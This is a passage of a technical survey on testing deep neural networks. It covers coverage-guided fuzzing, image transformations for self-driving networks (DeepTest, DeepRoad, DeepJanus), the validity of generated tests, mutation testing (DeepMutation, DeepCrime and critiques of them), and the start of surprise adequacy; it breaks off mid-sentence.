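where $q$ is 1 if the input activates a new neuron and $v$ is 1 if it causes a violation. A violating input is therefore at least ten times as likely to become a parent as one that only raises coverage. Small changes to an image that the network already misclassifies will often produce another misclassified image. The number of specifications with at least one violation would be more informative, but Zhang and Sui don't report it.

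Neuron coverage still helps decide which inputs to keep, but it is now a secondary signal. On the traffic-sign networks, both methods reached 100% coverage, after which coverage could no longer guide the search, but the batch fuzzer still found four times as many violations. Zhang and Sui attribute the gain mainly to speed and acknowledge that neuron coverage does not necessarily correlate with finding violations. They used the same coverage criterion in every configuration, so their experiments can't show whether the fuzzer would find fewer failures without it.

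## Image transformations and generated driving scenes

A driving network will encounter rain, fog, glare and a camera that has slipped out of position on real roads, but it is unlikely to encounter random pixel noise. From 2017 on, researchers built tools that imitate these real conditions. The tools change an image far more than most adversarial attacks do, so the scene may become unrecognisable or its correct answer may change.

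### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tests networks that receive images from a car's front camera and output a steering angle. It applies nine transformations to real road images. One changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, as DeepXplore's lighting rule does, and another changes contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. Four others shift, scale, shear or rotate the image to imitate a different camera position. The last three add blur, fog or rain, using Photoshop filters for the fog and rain.

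Trying every combination would take too long, so DeepTest uses a greedy search guided by neuron coverage:

1. Take the newest image from a stack that at first contains only the seeds.
2. Pick two transformations with random settings, taking one from those that have already raised coverage for this image, if there are any.
3. Apply both and measure the coverage.
4. If coverage rises, save the result as a test, add it to the stack and remember both transformations.
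5. Return to step 2, and move on to the next image after a set number of failed attempts.

In the part of one network that processes images, 100 seeds covered 46% of the neurons. Applying seven of the transformations one at a time produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The greedy search reached 88% with 254 images. It can transform a saved image again, so changes can accumulate, and unlike DeepHunter, it does not limit the total change.

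### How far the steering may vary

Rain should not change the direction of the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same. Requiring exactly the same angle would flag harmless differences. DeepTest therefore accepts an answer if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the transformed image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses $\lambda$.

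Steering angles are scaled so that 1 is the car's maximum of 25° to the left and −1 is 25° to the right. Chauffeur, one of the networks, has an MSE of 0.06. With $\lambda = 5$, the squared difference between its output and the driver's angle may be up to $5 \times 0.06 = 0.3$, which is a difference of about 0.55, or 13.7°. Suppose the driver steered at 0.10 and the network outputs 0.15 for the dry road but −0.50 for the rainy copy. The squared difference for the rainy copy is $0.60^2 = 0.36$, so DeepTest reports an error.

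The formula compares the network's output with the human driver's steering, not with the network's output for the original image. It therefore needs labelled images, and it can attribute an existing error to the transformation. If the network had output −0.40 for the dry road, the squared difference would be 0.25, which is acceptable. An output of −0.45 in the rain would give 0.3025, which counts as an error even though the rain changed the steering by only 1.25°.

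Less accurate networks also get more tolerance. Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, can be wrong by up to 17.7° and still pass, so the answer of −0.50 would pass. Rambo, with an MSE of 0.05, can be wrong by up to 12.5°. These are large errors for a car that can steer 25° at most, and smaller errors could still be dangerous.

Tian and colleagues note that some transformations, such as rotating an image by 30°, can change the correct steering angle. For single transformations other than fog and rain, DeepTest therefore counts errors only at settings where the network's MSE stays within $\epsilon$ of its value on the original images. This removes many tests in which the correct angle has changed, but it would also remove a brightness change that left the correct angle the same and made the network fail on almost every image.

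### What DeepTest found

Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo had all done well in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The table gives the errors for $\lambda = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, and how many of them Tian and colleagues judged to be false positives when they inspected the images.

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
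| Single, except fog and rain | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

Of the 6,339 total errors, 130 (2%) were false positives. The rate was much higher in some cases, such as Rambo's rain errors, where 11 of 27 were false. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their inspection was subjective.

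Almost two thirds of the errors come from Rambo in fog, and many of those may have the same cause. The totals also depend heavily on the tolerance. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduces the fog errors from 9,018 to 2,801 and the rain errors from 6,133 to 63. With $\epsilon$ at 0.03, the errors from the other single transformations fall from 23,391 to 3.

Tian and colleagues justify using neuron coverage by its correlation with the steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. At most, this shows that different steering angles activate different numbers of neurons, not that an image that activates new neurons is more likely to cause an error.

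Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on its original data plus about two thirds of a set of artificial fog and rain images, and tested it on the rest. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered images. The training and test images had the same artificial effects and came from a random split of the same recording, so nearly identical neighbouring frames could appear in both sets. The improvement may not carry over to real rain or to another road.

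### DeepRoad: snow and rain from a generative network

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather looks artificial. Its rain is drawn as lines over a sharp image, whereas rain on a real camera usually blurs the view. If a network fails on such an image, the tester can't tell whether the network or the image is at fault. Simple filters also can't add convincing snow, because snow looks different on a road than on a tree.

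DeepRoad uses UNIT, a generative network that translates images from one setting to another. One encoder, $E_1$, compresses sunny images into lists of numbers, and another, $E_2$, does the same for snowy images. The generators $G_1$ and $G_2$ turn these lists into sunny and snowy images, respectively. Both encoders use the same format, so $G_2$ can take a list from $E_1$, and $G_2(E_1(x))$ is the snowy version of a sunny image $x$.

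UNIT doesn't need photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. Its training has three goals:

- Each encoder and its generator should reproduce their own images.
- The generated images should fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell them from real ones.
- Translating an image to the other weather and back should return the original, which encourages the network to preserve the road's shape.

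The sunny images came from Udacity's recordings. For each kind of bad weather, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 frames from a single YouTube video, so the generated weather may reflect one camera and one day.

DeepRoad counts an inconsistency if the network's angles for the sunny image and its translated copy differ by more than a chosen bound. Unlike DeepTest, it doesn't need the human driver's angle. Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity networks, Autumn and Rwightman:

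| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn's results are strange because every rainy frame that changed the model's predicted steering angle by more than 10° also changed it by more than 40°. If the car's maximum is 25° each way, as in DeepTest's account of the Udacity data, a change that large would turn the steering from nearly full lock on one side to nearly full lock on the other.

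Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use earlier frames as a recurrent network would. Another possible cause is that Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent movement between frames. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the snow or rain could change abruptly between frames and produce movement that no real camera would record. In that case, many of Autumn's errors would come from the way DeepRoad generates its tests.

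Rwightman was the most consistent network, but consistency alone doesn't show that a network drives well, and Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above it in the competition. The paper doesn't give the number of frames tested in each kind of weather, so readers can't turn the counts into failure rates. Its evidence that the images are realistic is a visual comparison with frames from the videos.

### DeepJanus: finding where failures begin

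In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) present DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. Together the pairs trace the "frontier of behaviours", where the system starts to fail. A good system should fail only on inputs so extreme that they no longer belong to its task.

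DeepJanus alters a description of the input instead of its pixels. It converts a handwritten digit into a set of smooth curves, moves one of the points that define them, and converts the result back into a 28 × 28 image. For driving, it moves the points that define the centre line of a road. A simulator then builds the road, and the network drives a car along it. The road must stay inside a fixed-size square and must not cross itself.

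The search evolves a population of pairs $x = (m_1, m_2)$ with two scores. It maximises $f_1$ and minimises $f_2$:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{spars}(x, A) - k\,\mathrm{dist}(m_1, m_2), \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} e(m_1)\,e(m_2) & \text{if this is positive,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term $\mathrm{spars}(x, A)$ is the pair's distance from the nearest pair in the archive $A$, so $f_1$ rewards new pairs whose two members are alike. The function $e$ is positive if the system succeeds and negative if it fails. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre.

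Suppose the lane is 4 metres wide, and the car strays 1.5 metres from the centre on one road and 1.8 metres on a similar one. Then $e$ is 0.5 for the first road and 0.2 for the second, and $f_2$ is 0.1. If a slightly sharper bend on the second road makes the car stray 2.3 metres, its $e$ becomes −0.3 and $f_2$ drops to −1, so the pair now lies on the frontier.

Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each system. A failure on a digit was valid if a person still recognised the original digit, and a failure on a road was valid if every bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in American road design guidelines for the car's speed of 15 mph.

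| System | Failures examined | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.11% accuracy | 90 | 69 |
| Digit classifier, 84.34% accuracy | 90 | 82 |
| Driving network, trained on varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Driving network, trained on one winding road | 229 | 56 |

The clearest result came from driving, where the better network left its lane on only one valid road. The radius of that road's tightest bend was less than half a foot above the minimum. The better digit classifier still misread many recognisable digits. Only one person judged each digit, and average confidence in these was 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poor classifier's valid failures.

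Riccio and Tonella also propose measuring quality by the frontier's average distance from a simple reference input, such as a straight road, but this worked less well. For the failing digits, the distance was 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the poor one. For the failing roads, the distances were 57.2 and 55.6, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

DeepJanus tests driving in simulation and counts a failure only when the car leaves its lane. This is an important advantage over DeepTest and DeepRoad, which evaluate each steering angle separately. A car may recover from one bad angle when the next image arrives, so many of the errors those tools count might never take it out of its lane.

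### Are the generated tests still valid?

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image may look unrealistic, and its label may differ from its seed's. If a tool turns a 5 into a clear 6 and the network classifies it as a 6, the image is valid but the reported error is false.

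Dola and colleagues had earlier tested validity automatically with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses and reconstructs images. A VAE trained on handwritten digits reconstructs other digits well and unfamiliar images badly. They chose the validity threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothing. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they chose the threshold in the same way, using pictures of objects and animals for comparison.

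The share of invalid tests in their study averaged 42% but varied widely. On handwritten digits, the VAE rejected more than 90% of the tests from DeepXplore's occlusion rule but less than 1% of those with scattered black patches. It rejected 94% of the lighting rule's tests for one network, 63% for another and less than 1% for the other two. It rejected every DeepConcolic test. The choice of generative model also matters. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests on three of the digit networks and less than 1% on the fourth, whereas PixelCNN++ rejected all of them.

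Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's estimate to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search toward likely images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check validity, so the gain might be smaller under another measure of validity.

Riccio and Tonella compared such filters with human judgement. They generated 100 tests per tool for each digit dataset, always starting from a "5", and 20 per tool for ImageNet, always starting from a pizza. Two of the tools, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, alter the internal values of a generative network instead of pixels. Two of the 220 participants judged each image, and the study excluded images when they disagreed about validity. The last column is the product of the two before it, an estimate of the share of reported errors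 that are genuine.

| Dataset | Tool | Valid, Dola's filter | Valid, people | Valid tests that kept their label | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
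| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 61% | 9% | 5% |

The filter did especially badly on DeepXplore's handwritten digits, rejecting 65 images that people recognised and accepting all 18 that they didn't. Riccio and Tonella explain that MNIST digits always have a black background, so a grey one differs from the images the VAE learned from, though people can still read the digit. On ImageNet the filter accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people saw as incoherent patchworks. Across all the tools and datasets, the two automatic filters in the study agreed with people 78% of the time.

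These results suggest that Dola and colleagues' rejection rates are too high if a valid test is simply one that people can recognise. Their filter would keep about 60 of 1,000 lighting tests for the network with the 94% rejection rate. If people recognised those tests as often as they recognised DeepXplore's digits in the later study, about 810 would be valid.

Changed labels are a more serious problem for some tools. Guo and colleagues inspected DLFuzz's images themselves and found none whose subject had changed. Riccio and Tonella's later study broadly supports this finding on MNIST and on ImageNet, where 95% of the valid tests kept their label. Only half kept it on house numbers, so about half of DLFuzz's reported errors there would be false. The original DeepXplore is less prone to this problem because it compares networks instead of reusing the seed's label, but Riccio and Tonella tested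 a single-network version.

Some later tools combine several checks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes one that checks an image's features with a generative model and its pixels with a measure of perceived image quality.

Neither validity study included driving scenes, so their percentages can't be used to correct DeepTest's or DeepRoad's counts. A filter like Dola and colleagues' could also be unsuitable for driving scenes. If its training images were all sunny, it might reject a realistic snowy road because the data had no snow, even though these tests are meant to find such gaps.

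## Mutation testing

Coverage criteria measure which neurons a test suite activates, but not whether the suite would detect a fault in the network. Mutation testing measures this directly, by counting how many planted faults the suite detects. If the planted faults resemble real ones, a suite that misses many of them will probably miss real faults too.

Suppose the small network classifies a, b, c and d correctly, and a mutant has a weight of 8 on $h_3$ instead of 10. The output falls from 0.3 to 0.1 at a and c, stays at −0.5 at b, and falls from 0.1 to −0.1 at d. Only d detects the mutant, because it lies closest to the boundary between the classes. The suite {a, b, c} misses it despite having full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.

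Another mutant swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both neurons have a weight of −1 to the output, so the mutant computes the same function as the original and no test can detect it. Such equivalent mutants also occur in ordinary software, where they lower a test suite's score without revealing a weakness in it.

### MuNN and DeepMutation

Two teams independently adapted mutation testing to neural networks in 2018. MuNN, from Shen and colleagues, changes a trained network. Its five operators, or rules for making mutants, are to delete an input neuron, delete a hidden neuron, change an activation function, change a bias and change a weight.

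*An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* (Jahangirova and Tonella, 2019) describes MuNN's experiments on two MNIST networks. Shen and colleagues deleted between 1 and 20 neurons, and changed weights and biases by four amounts and in five proportions. They ran each mutant ten times because the operators choose their targets at random. They measured how far accuracy fell but didn't define how large a fall counts as detecting a mutant, so MuNN provides no mutation score.

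Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed two ways of making mutants. One is to change the training data or the training program and then train a new network:

| Operator | Change | Fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Data repetition | Duplicates some training examples | Collecting the same example from several sources |
| Label error | Gives some examples wrong labels | Mislabelling |
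| Data missing | Removes some examples | Accidental deletion |
| Data shuffle | Changes the order of the examples | Ignoring the effect of order on training |
| Noise perturbation | Adds noise to some examples | Rain, snow or dust in camera images |
| Layer removal | Deletes a layer | Leaving out a line of code |
| Layer addition | Adds a layer | Adding or duplicating a line of code |
| Activation function removal | Removes a layer's activation functions | Forgetting to include them |

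The five data operators can affect all classes or only one. Ma and colleagues wrote the three program operators specifically for deep learning, because ordinary mutation tools tend to make a training program crash or train obviously badly. Jahangirova and Tonella later found a similar problem with MutPy, a tool for ordinary Python code. Of the 389 mutants it produced from five training programs, 176 failed to run. They excluded another 68 for reasons such as never training or saving a network, and tested the remaining 145. Their largest test set detected only 50 of these.

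DeepMutation's other eight operators change the trained network directly, which avoids the cost of retraining:

| Operator | Change |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Adds random noise to weights |
| Weight shuffling | Rearranges the weights leading into a neuron |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets the weights leading out of a neuron to zero |
| Neuron activation inverse | Reverses the sign of a neuron's sum before the activation function |
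| Neuron switch | Swaps two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer deactivation | Cancels the effect of a layer |
| Layer addition | Inserts a layer or a copy of one |
| Activation function removal | Removes a layer's activation functions |

None of these operators corresponds to a particular human mistake. Ma and colleagues say that even the first group is meant to measure test data, not to simulate human faults directly.

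DeepMutation++, a 2019 successor to DeepMutation, extended the direct approach to recurrent networks. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that it has eight operators for feedforward networks and nine for recurrent ones. The recurrent operators change weights, the network's internal state, or the gates that control how much of this state it keeps from one step to the next. Unlike MuNN and the original DeepMutation, DeepMutation++ has a public implementation.

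### DeepMutation's score

Ma and colleagues found the ordinary mutation score too easy to satisfy, because one failing test is enough to detect a mutant, and a large test set almost always contains some image that a mutant gets wrong. They count classes instead. A suite detects a mutant on class $c$ if the original network correctly puts some test input in $c$ and the mutant doesn't. For a suite $T'$, a set of mutants $M'$ and a set of classes $C$,

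$$\mathrm{MutationScore}(T', M') = \frac{\sum_{m' \in M'} |\mathrm{KilledClasses}(T', m')|}{|M'| \times |C|}.$$

A mutant that the tests detect is usually called "killed". Suppose there are ten classes and two mutants, and the suite kills the first mutant on 4 classes and the second on 7. The score is (4 + 7) / (2 × 10) = 0.55. Under the ordinary definition it would be 1, since the suite kills both mutants.

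One misclassified image per class is enough for a full score, so a larger suite can score higher just because of its size. Ma and colleagues therefore also report the average share of the suite's inputs that the mutants misclassify. They discard any mutant that misclassifies more than 20% of the inputs, because it differs too much from the original to be a demanding test.

"DeepMutation" (2018) tested its method on two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, usually changing 1% of the data, weights or neurons. It compared test suites that sampled all ten classes evenly with suites of the same size in which about 80% of the images came from one randomly chosen class. The even suites had higher mutation scores in every comparison.

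This result follows largely from how the score is defined, because it counts classes and the uneven suites contain few images from nine of them. The average error rate doesn't have this bias, and it was also higher for the even suites in all 12 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the retrained mutants misclassified 17.20% of images in the even suites and 13.44% in the uneven ones. But if every class were the favoured one equally often, the two kinds of suite would have the same average error rate. Ma and colleagues drew only five pairs of suites for each setting, so the difference may come from which favoured classes they happened to draw.

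Ma and colleagues also scored each digit's test images separately. On the first MNIST network, 3s scored lowest, and they suggest adding harder images of 3s. But 3s would also score lowest if the network recognised them more reliably than other digits. On the second MNIST network, 3s had the fourth-highest score and 0s the lowest. A low score could therefore reflect either weak tests or a robust network.

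### Telling a fault from a different training run

Training starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in a random order. If a developer trains the same program twice on the same data, the two networks will give different outputs for some inputs even though neither has a new fault.

For example, suppose two such networks each misclassify 100 of 10,000 digits, 60 of them in common. The first network then correctly classifies 40 digits that the second gets wrong. If these 40 include at least one from every class, DeepMutation's formula gives a score of 1, even though the second network comes from an unchanged program.

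Ma and colleagues tried to remove this effect by fixing the random seeds and training on a single processor thread. This makes a training run repeatable, but any change to the data can still alter the course of training, so comparing a single pair of networks can't show how much of the difference comes from the fault.

Jahangirova and Tonella instead train the original and the mutant many times and compare the two sets of accuracies. The suite detects the mutant if the difference is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and Cohen's $d$ is at least 0.2. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread between runs:

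$$d = \frac{\bar{A}_{\mathrm{original}} - \bar{A}_{\mathrm{mutant}}}{s}.$$

Suppose the original averages 99.0% accuracy and the mutant 98.9%, over 20 runs each, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for both. Then $d$ is 1 and $p$ is about 0.003, so the suite detects the mutant. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, $d$ would be 0.2 and the same fall in accuracy could easily be chance.

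One misclassified input is enough to detect a mutant on a class under DeepMutation's definition, whereas the statistical definition requires the test suite's overall accuracy to change, so adding one excellent test to 10,000 others would make almost no difference.

### Which operators are useful

Jahangirova and Tonella applied this test to MuNN's and DeepMutation's operators on two MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and a driving network. They generated 23,760 mutated models and had to train 16,300 of them from scratch. They left out three of MuNN's five operators because DeepMutation has near-duplicates. Changing a weight is similar to Gaussian fuzzing, and deleting an input or hidden neuron is similar to blocking its effect.

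Jahangirova and Tonella analysed 20 mutation operators, counting some variants separately, and found that 17 produced useful mutants at some setting. The largest test set never detected data shuffling, data repetition or changes to biases. They suggest using these three as metamorphic relations instead, since a network should behave the same after such a change.

The other operators were useful only within certain limits. Small changes had no detectable effect, while large ones produced trivial mutants, which even a small or easy test suite detected. The table shows where detection began and where the mutants became trivial on one network for each dataset. The percentages are the shares of the training data, weights or neurons that the operator changed.

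| Operator | MNIST: detected from | MNIST: trivial from | CIFAR-10: detected from | CIFAR-10: trivial from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove images of one class | 75% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Remove images of all classes | 25% | 99% | 5% | 75% |
| Assign random wrong labels | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Shuffle weights | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Block neurons | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Switch neurons | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

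These results cast doubt on the DeepMutation experiments in which Ma and colleagues changed 1% of the training data. In most cases, Jahangirova and Tonella had to change at least a quarter of the data to detect an effect. Many of the differences that Ma and colleagues counted as detected faults may therefore have been ordinary variation between training runs.

A fixed limit on the fall in accuracy doesn't solve the problem. On MNIST, the statistical test detected the fault when 75% of the images of one digit were missing, but accuracy didn't fall by a percentage point in any run. Accuracy fell that far only when 99% were missing, and then in 21 of 25 runs. On CIFAR-10, some runs with 5% or 10% wrong labels lost more than a percentage point of accuracy, although the statistical test found no reliable difference.

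Jahangirova and Tonella also checked whether the statistical mutation score distinguishes strong test suites from weak ones. They put inputs that the original network misclassified or classified with low confidence into a difficult suite, and the rest into an easy one. The difficult suite scored higher on all four image networks. On the first MNIST network, it scored 70% and the easy suite scored 33%, while neuron coverage was 53% for both. They also say that a sample of half the test set always scored higher than a sample of 5%, but their table shows the opposite for one CIFAR-10 network, where the larger sample scored 57% and the smaller scored 65%.

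A developer can't tell from a low score which tests to add. If a mutant of the leap-year program with 200 in place of 400 survives, the developer can work out from the change which years would expose it, but a missing layer in a surviving network doesn't indicate which inputs would. DeepMetis, a later tool, automatically searches for new inputs that raise the mutation score, according to *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026).

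### DeepCrime: mutants based on real faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, based their mutation operators on real mistakes by developers. They examined three earlier studies of faults in deep learning programs, which drew on GitHub, Stack Overflow and, in one case, interviews. They excluded faults that make a program crash, because any test would reveal those. From the remaining faults they derived 35 operators, 24 of which DeepCrime implements.

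Five of the 24 mutation operators change the training data, such as by removing examples, mislabelling them or making the classes unbalanced. Others set an unsuitable learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), stop training too early, or change the activation function, the loss or the starting weights. All 24 take effect before training, so every mutant must be trained in full, and Humbatova and colleagues train each one 20 times.

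They keep the statistical test but raise the minimum for Cohen's $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5. When the test compares two sets of 20 accuracies, this change makes little difference, because a result is usually significant only when $d$ exceeds about 0.6.

DeepCrime's mutation score compares the test set with the training set. Suppose the training set detects missing data whenever at least 5% of the examples are gone, while the test set needs at least 25% to be gone. If the operator can remove up to 99%, the score is

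$$\frac{0.99 - 0.25}{0.99 - 0.05} = \frac{0.74}{0.94} = 0.79.$$

The overall score is the average across operators. Comparing with the training set avoids penalising a test set for missing equivalent mutants, which neither set can detect. The comparison assumes, however, that the training set is the most sensitive set available, so a test set gets no credit for detecting a fault that the training set misses.

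DeepCrime also calculates each input's killing probability, which is the share of paired training runs in which the original model's output is correct and the mutant's is wrong. If this happens in 6 of 20 pairs, the killing probability is 0.3. A mutant is trivial if this probability averages at least 0.9 over the training set. Mutant A is redundant if the inputs that detect mutant B also tend to detect A, because a test suite that detects B will then usually detect A.

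Humbatova and colleagues report that most of DeepCrime's mutants were detectable but not trivial, and that its mutation score separated strong test sets from weak ones much better than DeepMutation++ did. The main drawback is computing time. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which generating and analysing DeepCrime's mutants for one LeNet-5 took more than 123 hours.

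### From a verdict to a probability

Even with 20 training runs, a yes-or-no verdict can be unstable. If the true value of $d$ is about 0.6, the experiment has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance, so two developers could test the same mutant with the same suite and get opposite answers.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon and colleagues (2022) replace the single significance test with a probabilistic criterion for deciding whether a model counts as a mutant. They use Bayesian estimation, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity. On three networks and eight operators, this made the verdicts less likely to change when they repeated the analysis. They also measured how the approximation error depends on the number of trained networks. The method still needs many training runs for a precise answer,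 but developers can see how uncertain the answer is.

### What is under test?

Panichella and Liem (2021) argue in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that much of this work isn't mutation testing. In ordinary mutation testing, the tester changes the program and leaves the tests unchanged. Panichella and Liem compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes them. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program, and the labelled training examples are the tests.

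On this view, an operator that mislabels training examples changes the tests. It can show that good labels produce a better network than bad ones, but it is little help in judging the quality of a test suite. Operators that change the training program are ambiguous because that program only specifies how to produce the network. Only operators that change a trained network clearly fit the usual definition, and some of those represent faults that no training framework would introduce, such as a duplicated layer.

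Panichella and Liem also question whether two assumptions behind mutation testing apply to neural networks. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, so small changes resemble their mistakes. "Close to correct" has no clear meaning for a network, since developers don't expect it to get every example right, and a perfect fit to the training data usually indicates overfitting. The second assumption is that tests which detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. But nobody has settled what counts as a simple fault in a network, because repeating the training can change every weight.

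Ma and colleagues instead compare the training data and training program to source code, because together they determine how the network behaves. The test suite they measure is normally a separate dataset, so changing the training labels does not alter it. This answers much of the objection about changed tests. However, Ma and colleagues also used training images as test suites in some experiments, and DeepCrime uses the training set as its standard of comparison, so the two roles sometimes overlap.

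The objection about realism is harder to answer with a definition. DeepCrime, published in the same year, partly answers it by using faults that developers have reported. But a mutant can imitate the cause of a real fault without having similar effects. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite Panichella and Liem, therefore tested whether the inputs that expose mutants also expose real faults.

### Do the mutants behave like real faults?

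Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 real faults for which both a faulty and a corrected version were available. In 67 the fault was in the training program, and in the other 19 it was in the data. They made mutants from each corrected version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, and used five trained networks for each version. They then calculated every test input's killing probability for the mutant, $K_M(t)$, and for the real fault, $K_F(t)$, and compared them in two ways:

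$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t K_M(t)}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(K_M(t), K_F(t))}.$$

Suppose three inputs have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant, and 0.6, 0.4 and 1 for the real fault. The minimums add up to 1, so coupling is 1/1.2 = 0.83 and similarity is 1/2.2 = 0.45. Coupling is high because the inputs that detect the mutant nearly always detect the fault, but similarity is lower because the third input detects only the fault.

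DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, with ties counting in DeepCrime's favour. Most of its operators had a median coupling above 0.5. The best of DeepMutation++'s operators, neuron effect blocking, reached about 0.5, and the operators that changed whole layers did worst.

Similarity was much lower, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators and below 0.2 for all of DeepMutation++'s. For faults in the data, no mutant closely matched the real fault. Coupling is higher than similarity because a severe fault can affect most inputs, including nearly all of those that detect a much milder mutant.

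The comparison may also favour DeepCrime for a reason unrelated to realism. DeepCrime's mutants and the networks with real faults both come from separate training runs, so both can fail on borderline inputs that the original happened to get right. DeepMutation++ changes the original network directly, so its mutants don't share this source of errors. Retraining the corrected program without mutation would show how much overlap comes from retraining alone, but Ahmed and colleagues compare only the two tools' mutants.

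DeepMutation++ mutates trained networks, which takes far less time than retraining them. Ahmed and colleagues cite a roughly 150-fold difference from TEASMA, a method that uses mutation scores to predict how many faults a test set will detect. The operators that best fit Panichella and Liem's definition are therefore faster to apply but, on this evidence, less realistic.

Ahmed, Dapaah and colleagues tried to reduce the computation DeepCrime needs by keeping only its more useful settings. They scored each mutant on its similarity to a real fault and on its resistance, which is high if few inputs detect the mutant and those inputs detect few other mutants. The two scores were largely unrelated, so a mutant that is hard to detect isn't necessarily realistic. Median similarity was again low, at roughly 0.15 to 0.30, though some mutants exceeded 0.6.

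They chose settings on three collections of faults and tested them on a fourth. The number of mutants fell from 4,939 to 2,194, while median resistance and similarity hardly changed. Deleting the same number of mutants at random would probably have had little effect on the medians too. A better measure of the selection is the share of mutants that scored at or above the median on both qualities, which rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

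## Scoring inputs by surprise and uncertainty

Mutation scores and most coverage criteria rate a whole test suite. A developer who has 100,000 unlabelled images and enough money to label 1,000 of them needs to rate individual images. Labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years, according to *DeepGini*. Researchers proposed two kinds of score for choosing which inputs to label first. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. DeepGini measures how uncertain the network's prediction is.

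### Two measures of surprise

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that the earlier criteria only count neurons or sections, and so give little information about a single input. A boundary criterion, for instance, records that an activation has left its normal range but not how far outside it is. They instead record an "activation trace" for every training input, which lists the activations of a chosen set of neurons, often one layer. They then compare a new input's trace with the training traces in one of two ways.

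Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how common similar traces were in training. It places a small bell-shaped curve $K$ on every training trace and averages the heights of these curves at the new trace:

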